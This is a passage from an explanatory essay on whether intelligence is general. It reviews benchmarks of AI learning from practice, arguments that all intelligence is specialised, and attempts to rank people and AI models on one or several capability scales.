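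Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. The list uses GPT-6's adapter score, so the other scores probably come from adapters too.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a team called Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. According to ARC Prize, the team had won an earlier round with a small open model that treated each game as a programming problem. The result recalls Chollet's original worry that people who design a system for one benchmark can build in what they know about it. By his definition, that knowledge should count against the score. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn.

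### Learning from repeated practice

Puzzle games of this kind test fast learning. Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, to test whether models also improve at a long, complicated task with repetition. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training, and it needs little spatial reasoning. Epoch uses only the opening segment, which takes an experienced player two to four hours.

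Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results, from July. Models played the segment 10 or 30 times, could read the rulebook and take notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 of 21 objectives that one experienced player achieved. Scores had risen a little over the previous year, but only because newer models started from a higher level.

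Epoch identified where the models were failing to learn from practice. In this game, damage removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round this way and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day, and they did not get better at avoiding damage. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck may yield twice as many objectives as the worst. A written strategy guide from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the only problem. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

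Newer models have made the July finding out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a study in which 13 people completed the same task and the best of them got a perfect score. Starting with Astra, released in September, leading models scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best. Astra had found a way to use one card to avoid most of the game's fatigue and travel. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page about one of the benchmark's makers. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning than the discovery of "one weird trick".

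Astra could have earned a high score by finding the trick through practice or by reading the cards carefully at the start. To separate the two, Epoch AI compares a model's result after eight practice playthroughs with its result without practice. For the July models, the gain was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Models can now learn something from practice, though Epoch found little benefit from extending runs to 18 playthroughs before dropping the longer runs in September. The maximum score is 21, so models that start well also have less room to show a gain.

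Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, thought the setup held the models back. It found that the models left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with anecdotes instead of strategy, and it suggested making the models reorganize them regularly. Epoch refused because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure, but it agrees that the benchmark probably does not show the most that models can learn.

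### Whether learning ability is uneven too

Models seem to learn better when they can keep their full reasoning than when they must rely on notes. Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its notes. Models also depend on notes and summaries in Earthborne Rangers, where their gains from practice are modest. Neither test measures learning over weeks, an ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

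Even over a single day, the ranking of two learners can depend on when one looks. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, followed five models as they worked on 134 real-world tasks for 12 hours. Their average scores closely fitted a curve:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢₐ / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, Sₘₐₓ is the level it approaches, tₘᵢₐ is the time needed to get halfway there, and β controls how quickly the score rises. On the fitted curves, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both score about 30% after one hour. After 12 hours Opus 4.8 is ahead, by 51% to 48%. But GPT-5.5 has the higher limit, 60% against 55%, and would retake the lead after about 60 hours if the curves continued unchanged, though this is a long extrapolation from 12 hours of data. Some of the improvement may also come from having more time to work rather than from learning.

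The format of the task also matters. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of non-interactive puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. ARC Prize reports that the same models scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses could explain part of this gap. Still, the models' similar scores at working out the rules of fixed puzzles were a poor guide to how they would do in games they had to explore.

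None of these tests measures motor skills. ARC Prize's definition covers everything people can learn, so it seems to include physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which a language model can't try without a robot.

If learning is this uneven, then, as with skill, which of two systems ranks higher on a single scale can depend on how much weight each kind of learning gets. Researchers could look for a general factor in learning, as they have in skills, by giving many models a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and analyzing how much each model improves. They would need many repeated runs, because an improvement is the difference between two noisy scores. A strong general factor would make a system's place on Chollet's scale fairly insensitive to the choice of tasks, but without one, its place would depend on what someone wanted it to learn.

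## The view that all intelligence is specialised

If people and machines each learn some kinds of thing much faster than others, calling any of them general may be a mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and argue that AI research should give up AGI as its goal. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, worked at Meta for 12 years before starting the company AMI.

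According to Goldfeder and colleagues, people call human intelligence general for two reasons. An average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, handling objects and thinking about abstract ideas. Humanity as a whole seems able to specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it.

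On this view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easy because our ancestors' lives depended on it, but engineers have found it hard to build robots that walk well. Computers mastered chess decades ago, though people find it hard because it never mattered to their survival. If people's sense of what is easy or hard reflects their own evolutionary history, a list of abilities that seem basic to them is not a neutral measure of intelligence.

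Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is any good at chess. They answer that he is good only by human standards, since it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays far better.

Carlsen's losses to computers are good evidence that humans are not the best at everything, but weak evidence that human intelligence is not general, because they show how well people play chess rather than how many different things people can learn. Chess played no part in human evolution, yet most people can learn to play it.

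### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had made the same argument on The Information Bottleneck podcast, in *EP20* (2025), released on December 15. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports what followed. LeCun said that "general intelligence" really means human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized, and that our feeling of being general is an illusion. He said people are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search all the possible lines of play.

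Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had used "universal intelligence" in 2007 to mean the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Hassabis accepted that a finite system has to specialize to some extent in the problems it is learning. He argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called the human brain and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given unlimited time and memory.

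Hassabis also used the chess example to support the opposite conclusion. He found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

His point about invention is stronger than the rest of his reply. If people could adapt only to tasks that mattered in evolution, they would have no calculus and no aircraft. However, thousands of people designed the 747 with the help of instruments and centuries of written knowledge, so it is better evidence of what humanity can do than of what any one brain can do.

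The point about Turing machines proves less. Any laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. Being able to run every program is different from being able to find the right one from limited experience. Time also matters. A person could carry out a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper, but examining a million positions at one a minute, day and night, would take nearly two years.

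In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, which they doubt. This is true, but it applies to every physical system. A rule with 100 yes-or-no inputs needs an output for each of about 10³⁰ combinations. Most such rules have no pattern, so they could be stored only as a complete list, which no computer could hold. By this measure, a person and a thermostat are both extremely specialised, so it doesn't help us compare them.

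The two men disagreed mainly over what "general" should mean, and less about the AI of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that both had said, in separate remarks, that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, a family of mathematical results about the limits of learning. In 1996, the computer scientist David Wolpert published a version for problems with yes-or-no answers. Every learner gets exactly 50% of the cases it has not seen before right, on average over all possible problems of this kind.

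Suppose, for example, that each of four days is either sunny or rainy, which gives 16 possible sequences. One forecaster sees the first three days and always predicts that the fourth will be like the third. Another always predicts the opposite. Each is right for eight of the 16 sequences. No other method does better, because every three-day beginning appears in two sequences, one ending in sun and one in rain.

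Now suppose that the weather changes at most once in four days, which leaves only eight possible sequences. The forecaster who predicts more of the same is right for six of them, and the other is right for two. Neither forecaster has changed methods, but predicting more of the same now suits the weather.

Real problems have much more structure than most possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the data. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than a random string of ones and zeros could produce that string is less than one in 500,000, but real datasets usually compress well. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, in which there is nothing to learn, so it is very weak evidence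 of how one system would do across medicine, law and engineering.

Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. Such networks are designed for images in which neighboring pixels are related. That was not true here, but the network still made good predictions. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to the network's bias toward simple patterns, which suits both photographs and airline delays. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that followed simpler rules.

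A learner still needs some preference to start with. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The rule leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, including 0, but a more complicated formula also fits the three examples and turns 0 into 9. The examples cannot settle which rule is right. Success on earlier problems cannot settle it either, because expecting the next problem to resemble them takes a further assumption.

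A preference for rules that a short program can express works very widely. Solomonoff induction, an ideal learner with this preference, does worse than any computable rival by at most a fixed amount. That amount can be large if the rival has useful background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the ideal learner access to all the information already available, and prove that a rival can then do much better only if its code contains further information about the data.

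No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so it does not prove that anyone can build a universal learner, but it does suggest where a specialist's advantage comes from. With unlimited computing power and the specialist's information, a general learner would do almost as well as the specialist. The case for specialisation therefore has to rest on the resources that learning and computing require.

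### Specialists and limited resources

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system has a fixed amount of energy for learning and spreads it over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. A system that concentrates on fewer tasks should do better at them. Their example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it for that problem. They think the AI that folds proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry.

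The argument works for an infinite list of tasks, but a useful AI needs to do only a finite number. In that case, the energy needed depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose 100 tasks each take 10 units of energy to learn separately, or 1,000 units in total. If eight of the 10 units go toward abilities that all the tasks require, such as understanding instructions, one system could learn those abilities once and need only 208 units for all 100 tasks. Training separate specialists would then waste energy unless combining the tasks made the system noticeably worse at them.

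Training on one task sometimes harms performance on another, an effect called "negative transfer" that Goldfeder and colleagues cite. How often this happens is an empirical question, closely related to the choice between the "deep" and "contingent" explanations of why AI models' scores rise together. The history of the field mostly favors shared learning. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers replaced separate, hand-designed methods for images and text with a few kinds of neural network, and increasingly with just one, the transformer.

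Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to perform worse than specialized systems unless it develops specialized parts, for instance by sending different questions to different parts of the model. This exception makes their prediction difficult to test, because they could explain any successful generalist as a set of specialists. Users could still reasonably call such a system general, because it would do both jobs.

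#### Kelly's case against a ladder of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an earlier case for specialization in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website, The Technium. He compares a scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish up to humans. All living species have an equally long line of surviving ancestors, so he prefers a diagram that puts humans on the same outer ring as clams and bacteria. He argues that intelligence has no ladder either. Scientists cannot rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

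The conclusion does not follow from the examples, because even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine that was ahead of people on all of them would be smarter however one weighed them. Kelly needs a further reason to think that no such machine will exist, and he offers engineering trade-offs. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs but none very well, and he expects the same of any general mind. He adds that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

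Critics soon disagreed about how strong these arguments were. Erik Hoel called Kelly's objections "pretty sensible" in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* found them unconvincing. Another reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, accused Kelly and Hoel of confusing the limits of evolved brains with the limits of intelligence in general.

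That last criticism is a good one. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, whereas a company that wants more computing power can build another data center. Fixed resources force strict trade-offs, but a system with growing resources can get better at two things at once, even if it could have improved more at one of them. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

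#### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single general agent. These services are a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can expand to tasks that none of its members could do before. Together, they could provide superhuman ability in every field without any of them having broad, long-term goals.

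Unlike Kelly, Drexler accepts that AI can surpass people in every area. He attributes this generality to a whole collection of AI systems rather than to one agent. One could measure the collection's progress by the share of human tasks it covers, but that would measure the progress of an industry, and no individual system would need to advance along that scale.

Developers have since built large models that can each translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, so this work is not neatly divided among specialist systems. But a general model can provide many of Drexler's services by doing one bounded job at a time and then stopping. His proposal is therefore more useful as advice on how to organize AI than as evidence that a single system cannot be general.

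### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI research to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They reject well-known definitions of AGI and intelligence for failing at least one of these tests:

| Definition | Main objection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
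| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring skills | Inconsistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks at or above human level | Not feasible | It would take unlimited resources |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | It covers every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Cannot be assessed | The set of tasks keeps growing |

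The table in their paper also lists OpenAI's definition a second time, with a different objection and a mistaken attribution to Morris and colleagues.

The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general", which can describe something limited. A general store, for example, does not sell everything. Hendrycks and colleagues list the ten abilities they mean, so researchers can test a system against their definition whether or not "general" is a good name for the result. The objection to Morris and colleagues is also weak. They ask for human-level performance on a wide range of tasks, which is far short of unlimited ability and which humanity already achieves with limited resources.

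Majumdar (2026) makes this complaint more precisely in *The Relativity of AGI*. Majumdar agrees that people are not general in any formal sense, and shows that a claim of generality is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. Majumdar considers a claim without these details undefined rather than false. Once they are specified, "AGI" can refer to something, but only relative to a particular set of tasks, and even a small change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer qualifies.

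Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". An SAI could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. It would not need these skills at the start, and they would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new ones. They accept that this is close to Chollet's definition but reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

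SAI does not clearly pass the paper's own tests. The paper objects that assessing a system against OpenAI's definition would take an ever-growing set of tasks, but measuring speed of adaptation also requires choosing tasks for the system to adapt to. If a sample of tasks is enough to assess SAI, it should also be enough for OpenAI's definition. The paper also leaves "useful" undefined, so it is unclear which tasks outside the human range count.

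#### Whether speed of adaptation is a single scale

The proposal keeps two parts of the idea of a single path. It has an endpoint, which a system reaches only if it can learn to beat people at every human task. Researchers could also use speed to rank systems that have not reached that endpoint. The proposal drops the idea that abilities must arrive in a fixed order.

Ranking systems by speed, like ranking them by Chollet's measure, may give different results depending on how much weight each kind of task gets. The ranking can also depend on the target level of performance. In ByteDance's tests, the model that led after 12 hours seemed to have the lower maximum performance, so it could reach a moderate level first but never reach a higher one.

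Speed is also a cruder measure than Chollet's, because it does not correct for prior knowledge. A Spanish speaker will usually learn Portuguese faster than someone who speaks only English, but that does not make the Spanish speaker a better learner. Someone who just wants the work done soon may not mind that speed measures preparation as well as adaptability.

The Decoder reports that LeCun doubts current language models are intelligent, because he thinks real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training. This standard treats intelligence as something a system can have or lack, whatever its particular skills. That is hard to reconcile with the view that all abilities are specialized, unless solving unfamiliar problems is itself a specialty.

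## Whether people and AI systems can be ranked on one scale

Ranking a person against an AI system is easy if one dominates the other. The difficulty starts when each is ahead at something. Suppose a system scores 95 in mathematics and 40 on visual puzzles, while a person scores 50 and 80. Neither dominates, and the winner depends on how one combines the scores:

| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
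|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 61.6 | 40 |
| Person | 50 | 80 | 65 | 63.2 | 50 |

The system ranks higher on the plain average, and the person ranks higher on the other two summaries. The ranking also depends on the weights. If mathematics counts for a share w of the total and puzzles for the rest, the system scores 40 + 55w and the person scores 80 − 30w. The person scores higher when w is below about 0.47, and the system scores higher when it is above that.

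Whenever two ability profiles cross, meaning each is ahead on at least one ability, their ranking depends on how the abilities are weighted. Putting all the weight on an ability where the lower-ranked profile is ahead always reverses the ranking.

If one test-taker outscores another on every ability, the first ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Such dominance is rare when there are many unrelated abilities. With ten, the chance that one of two randomly chosen test-takers dominates the other is one in 512. If every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 and scores are normally distributed, the chance rises to two in eleven. Strong correlations therefore make ranking much easier, but the high correlations between AI benchmarks come from comparisons among AI models, and including people could change them.

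### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any single score for general intelligence depends on arbitrary choices. Suppose we divide cognition into kinds of task, give each a weight and calculate a total. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different result. They think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they see no neutral way to list those goals and environments. A list that people draw up will favor human strengths and is unlikely to include sensing electric fields in water or working out a hundred digits of pi in one's head.

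The argument is convincing against an exact score, but a ranking requires much less precision. In the example, people who disagree about whether mathematics should count for 50% or 80% of the total still agree that the system is ahead. A particular purpose can narrow the range of weights further. For example, an accounting firm would give little weight to visual puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs are much narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Their argument is strongest when the two sides are close overall but have very different strengths and weaknesses, which describes people and the leading AI models fairly well.

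Majumdar formalizes this point by proving that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the mix of tasks. The proof uses extreme mixes, one made up entirely of a task the system does well and the other entirely of a task it does badly, so it does not show that realistic mixes would give different results. Another theorem shows that the lowest average a system can receive under any weighting is its score on its weakest task, which is 40 for the system in the example and 50 for the person. A guarantee that holds for all weightings therefore requires measuring this lowest score, the capability floor.

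Majumdar also writes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system. This is too strong as a general claim, because the proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition permits. Small changes can disqualify only systems that are already close to the limit. If a definition allows failure on 10% of tasks, a system that fails on 9.5% could lose its status if tasks it cannot do made up another 0.6% of the mix. For a system that fails on 2%, the change would have to be about 8%.

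### What a one-dimensional model rules out

Epoch AI's index does not use hand-chosen weights. Capability is the only property of a test-taker in its formula. When a person and an AI system are compared, the index therefore predicts that whichever of them has the higher capability will have the higher expected score on every benchmark, regardless of difficulty, as long as the benchmarks' slopes are positive.

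No choice of capabilities can reproduce the example, because the system would have to be more capable than the person to lead in mathematics and less capable to trail on puzzles. The best compromise is to give the system the higher capability and the puzzle test a slope close to zero, which in effect leaves the puzzles out of the ranking. The formula then predicts about 60 for both on the puzzles, 20 points too high for the system and 20 too low for the person.

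Random error can produce small crossings, so a few of them would not refute a single scale. But if the puzzle test has 100 questions, the 40-point difference is more than six times its standard error, so random error is unlikely to explain it.

### Adding people to the Epoch scale

In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tries to put people on this scale by treating groups of them as if they were AI models. The lab collected published human scores and sorted them into levels. "Average humans" were mostly crowd workers, "skilled generalists" had advanced education in another field, "domain experts" had doctoral-level training in the subject, and "top performers" included the best mathematicians and test-takers. Committees formed separate groups.

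With all 38 benchmarks included, the average humans ranked as more capable than the domain experts, partly because of missing data. The average humans had mostly taken tests of common sense, which are easy for people but were hard for AI models. On a scale that measures difficulty by how AI models perform, passing such tests counts for a lot. The skilled generalists had taken almost only difficult science exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, they scored 21.9%, a little worse than guessing.

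The lab then tried filling some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, who still ranked higher than they should have. The lab suspects that more data would fix this too. Complete data would put the groups of people in a sensible order, but people and many AI models would still differ in which tests they find hard. Most people find visual puzzles easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while the opposite is true for many AI models.

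For its main analysis, the lab therefore left out eight benchmarks designed to be easy for people, including ARC-AGI. The expected order appeared:

| Group or model | Estimated capability |
|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performer | 4.53 |

Leaving out a benchmark gives it a weight of zero. The lab's finding that leading models outperformed domain experts in May 2025 therefore applies to technical and scientific exams, as the lab makes clear. It does not show that people and AI systems fit on one scale, because the lab had first removed the tests that fit a single scale least well.

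The distances in the table are less reliable than the order. The gap between domain experts and top performers, 1.99, is twice the gap between average humans and skilled generalists, 0.99. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains that such distances depend on the S-shaped curve the researcher assumes. Another curve that fits the scores just as well could stretch one part of the scale and shrink another without changing the order. The lab extended a straight line along this scale to forecast that AI would reach the level of top performers in October 2027, so its forecast depends on the same assumption.

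### A model with four axes

In late August 2026 the lab replaced the single capability with four, and included nine groups of people and the benchmarks it had previously removed. The expected score is now:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The four θs are a test-taker's abilities, and the four a's are the benchmark's loadings, which determine how much each ability counts. The loadings are all positive, so greater ability never lowers a score. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score expected from guessing. On an exam with four options per question, g is 0.25, and a test-taker whose weighted abilities exactly equal the difficulty should get 62.5%.

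Under this formula, a person can score higher than a model on one test and lower on another. Suppose two tests each have a difficulty of 1 and give no credit for guessing. The first draws only on puzzle-solving and the second only on scientific knowledge, each with a loading of 1. A person with an ability of 2 in puzzle-solving and 0 in scientific knowledge should get 73% on the first test and 27% on the second. A model with these two abilities swapped should get the reverse scores.

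The four axes are the ones that best fit the data, and the lab named each after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Leading models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and a visual test | Probably above average humans, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry and biology exams, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
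| Agentic capabilities | Long professional and software tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests that many models had nearly mastered | Unknown |

People score higher than AI systems in the estimates for the last axis, but no leading model has been given the tests that define it. Most of those tests were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier.

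Every model since 2023, including some that nobody would have trusted to run an experiment, scores above every human group on the science axis. On one of the chemistry exams, domain experts scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%. The lab concludes that the exams mainly reward broad recall, which makes the result less impressive than it looks.

Leading models were ahead of domain experts on science but behind them on fluid intelligence, so which group ranks higher depends on how those abilities are weighted. On the lab's main estimates, leading models had already matched or passed average humans on all three axes where both had been tested. If those estimates are right, no choice of weights for these axes would put the average person ahead.

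The lab ran the statistical estimation ten times, and that conclusion depends on which run is used. Six runs produced the results above, while the other four placed the groups of people differently and showed leading models still below average humans on fluid intelligence. Both sets of results fit the scores equally well.

The instability comes from a lack of data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the typical test-taker has about six scores. To get a usable answer, the lab had to add two assumptions. It required more expert groups of people to be at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and it favored solutions in which each new release in a family of models was better than the last. Without both assumptions, different runs produced different sets of axes. With both assumptions but only three axes, the results again differed between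 runs.

The model assumes that crowd workers are not better than chemists at any kind of task, so it cannot be evidence that human groups can be ranked on a single scale. The comparison between people and AI systems is less constrained, because the lab did not impose an order between them.

Even so, the case against a single axis is strong. When the lab hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the four-axis model beat a one-axis model fitted to the same benchmarks by about 1,000 points, give or take 33, on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Adding the two assumptions to a four-axis model improved its result by only about 107 points, so most of the gain came from the extra axes.

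The estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, which needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so the fluid intelligence result is probably out of date. But Astra scored almost 40 points below people on Guo and colleagues' questions about everyday scenes. Strong performance on puzzles evidently does not guarantee an understanding of everyday scenes, and a fuller set of tests might need a fifth axis.

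### Why models line up with one another but not with people

A single scale works fairly well for ranking AI models, but badly for ranking models and people together. One explanation is that AI models share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs from the one people share.

Suppose every model scores 10 points above its overall level in mathematics and 10 points below it on visual puzzles, while every person has the opposite pattern. A model at level 60 scores 70 and 50, so it beats a model at level 50, which scores 60 and 40, on both. People can be ranked against each other in the same way. But a person at level 60 scores 50 and 70, so neither that person nor the model at level 60 is better on both. A model must be at least 20 points above a person's level to match or beat that person on both.

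Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, found a pattern of this kind among six models from Google and OpenAI. They took more than 19,000 questions from existing benchmarks and had two AI models rate from 0 to 5 how much each question demanded abilities such as planning or memory. After merging abilities that tended to occur together, they estimated the level each of the six models could reach on eight dimensions.

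The profiles had very similar shapes. Factual memory, language and social understanding were the strongest dimensions, and planning, reasoning about how to use things, and keeping track of objects were the weakest. Differences between dimensions were much larger than differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average over the eight dimensions (3.70), followed by Gemini 3 Flash (3.38), and the other four models averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9.

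This supports the explanation only indirectly, because Prunty and colleagues did not profile any people. The shape may also come partly from the rating scales, because a demand of 4 on memory and a demand of 4 on social understanding are not equally difficult in any absolute sense. If the scale for keeping track of objects were harsher than the others, every model would look weak at that skill. The models' shapes were also not identical. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, against 2.37 for the next best model, but the models differed little in knowledge and language.

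Lewis proposes the same explanation in more general terms. He thinks that human brains are similar enough to one another that one axis can describe them, and that the same is true of large language models, but that the two axes correlate poorly. He expects the general factor would look weaker if AI models took human intelligence tests or people took AI benchmarks. He gives no data for this, although it fits the failure of the lab's one-axis model.

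It would also explain how language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, without having the other abilities that may go with a high score in people.

#### Scales that do not depend on who takes the test

If the structure of abilities depends on who takes the tests, researchers could try to define the abilities first. The ADeLe Team, whose method Prunty and colleagues adapted, does this with 18 abilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Experts described each level of demand, and an AI model uses these descriptions to rate test questions. A system's ability is then the level of demand it can usually handle.

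The team's main criticism of indexes such as Epoch's is that they can only detect abilities on which the tested systems differ. If every model in a generation has an ability, or every model lacks it, the ability doesn't appear in the results because it can't explain differences between their scores. This is a serious weakness in a scale meant to include people. An ability that all people have and all current models lack would be among the most important differences between the two groups, and a factor analysis of models alone would miss it.

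Scales defined in advance should be more stable, and they seem to predict reasonably well. The team used profiles of 15 models to predict which questions each model would get right on unfamiliar kinds of task. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the predictions rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These results come from the method's developers, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

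Researchers could place a person and an AI system on the same 18 scales, but if each scored higher on some scales, the scores alone would not rank them. Someone would have to decide how much each scale counts.

### Three formal measures

#### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence is an attempt to derive the weights from mathematics and avoid human preferences. It scores an agent by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

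universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count more. The result is a single number for any agent, human or artificial. As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate it exactly.

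The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose the program for one environment is 2 bits long and the program for another is 5 bits long on one computer, and these lengths are swapped on a second computer. Agent A gets a reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.3 in the second, and Agent B gets the reverse. If only these two environments are counted, A scores 0.23 and B scores 0.10 on the first computer, and their scores are swapped on the second.

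An agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference computer. Mathematicians had hoped the choice would matter little, because program lengths on any two general-purpose computers differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but even a 10-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, for any agent a computer could run, some reference computer gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They also proved that some reference computer gives AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to be optimal, a score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

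The computers in these proofs are contrived. A rule that allowed only simple, natural computers might exclude them, but no such rule is generally accepted yet. Anyone using universal intelligence as a measure therefore still has to choose the weights, by choosing a computer.

#### Capability and generality

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021 measuring capability and generality separately. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, and its generality depends on how sharply the curve falls.

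If tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 100, one agent might solve every task up to 50 and none above it, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 50, but the first is as general as an agent with that capability can be, because it never fails at a task easier than one it can do. The second can do some of the hardest tasks but fails at some of the easiest, which is close to what people mean by jaggedness.

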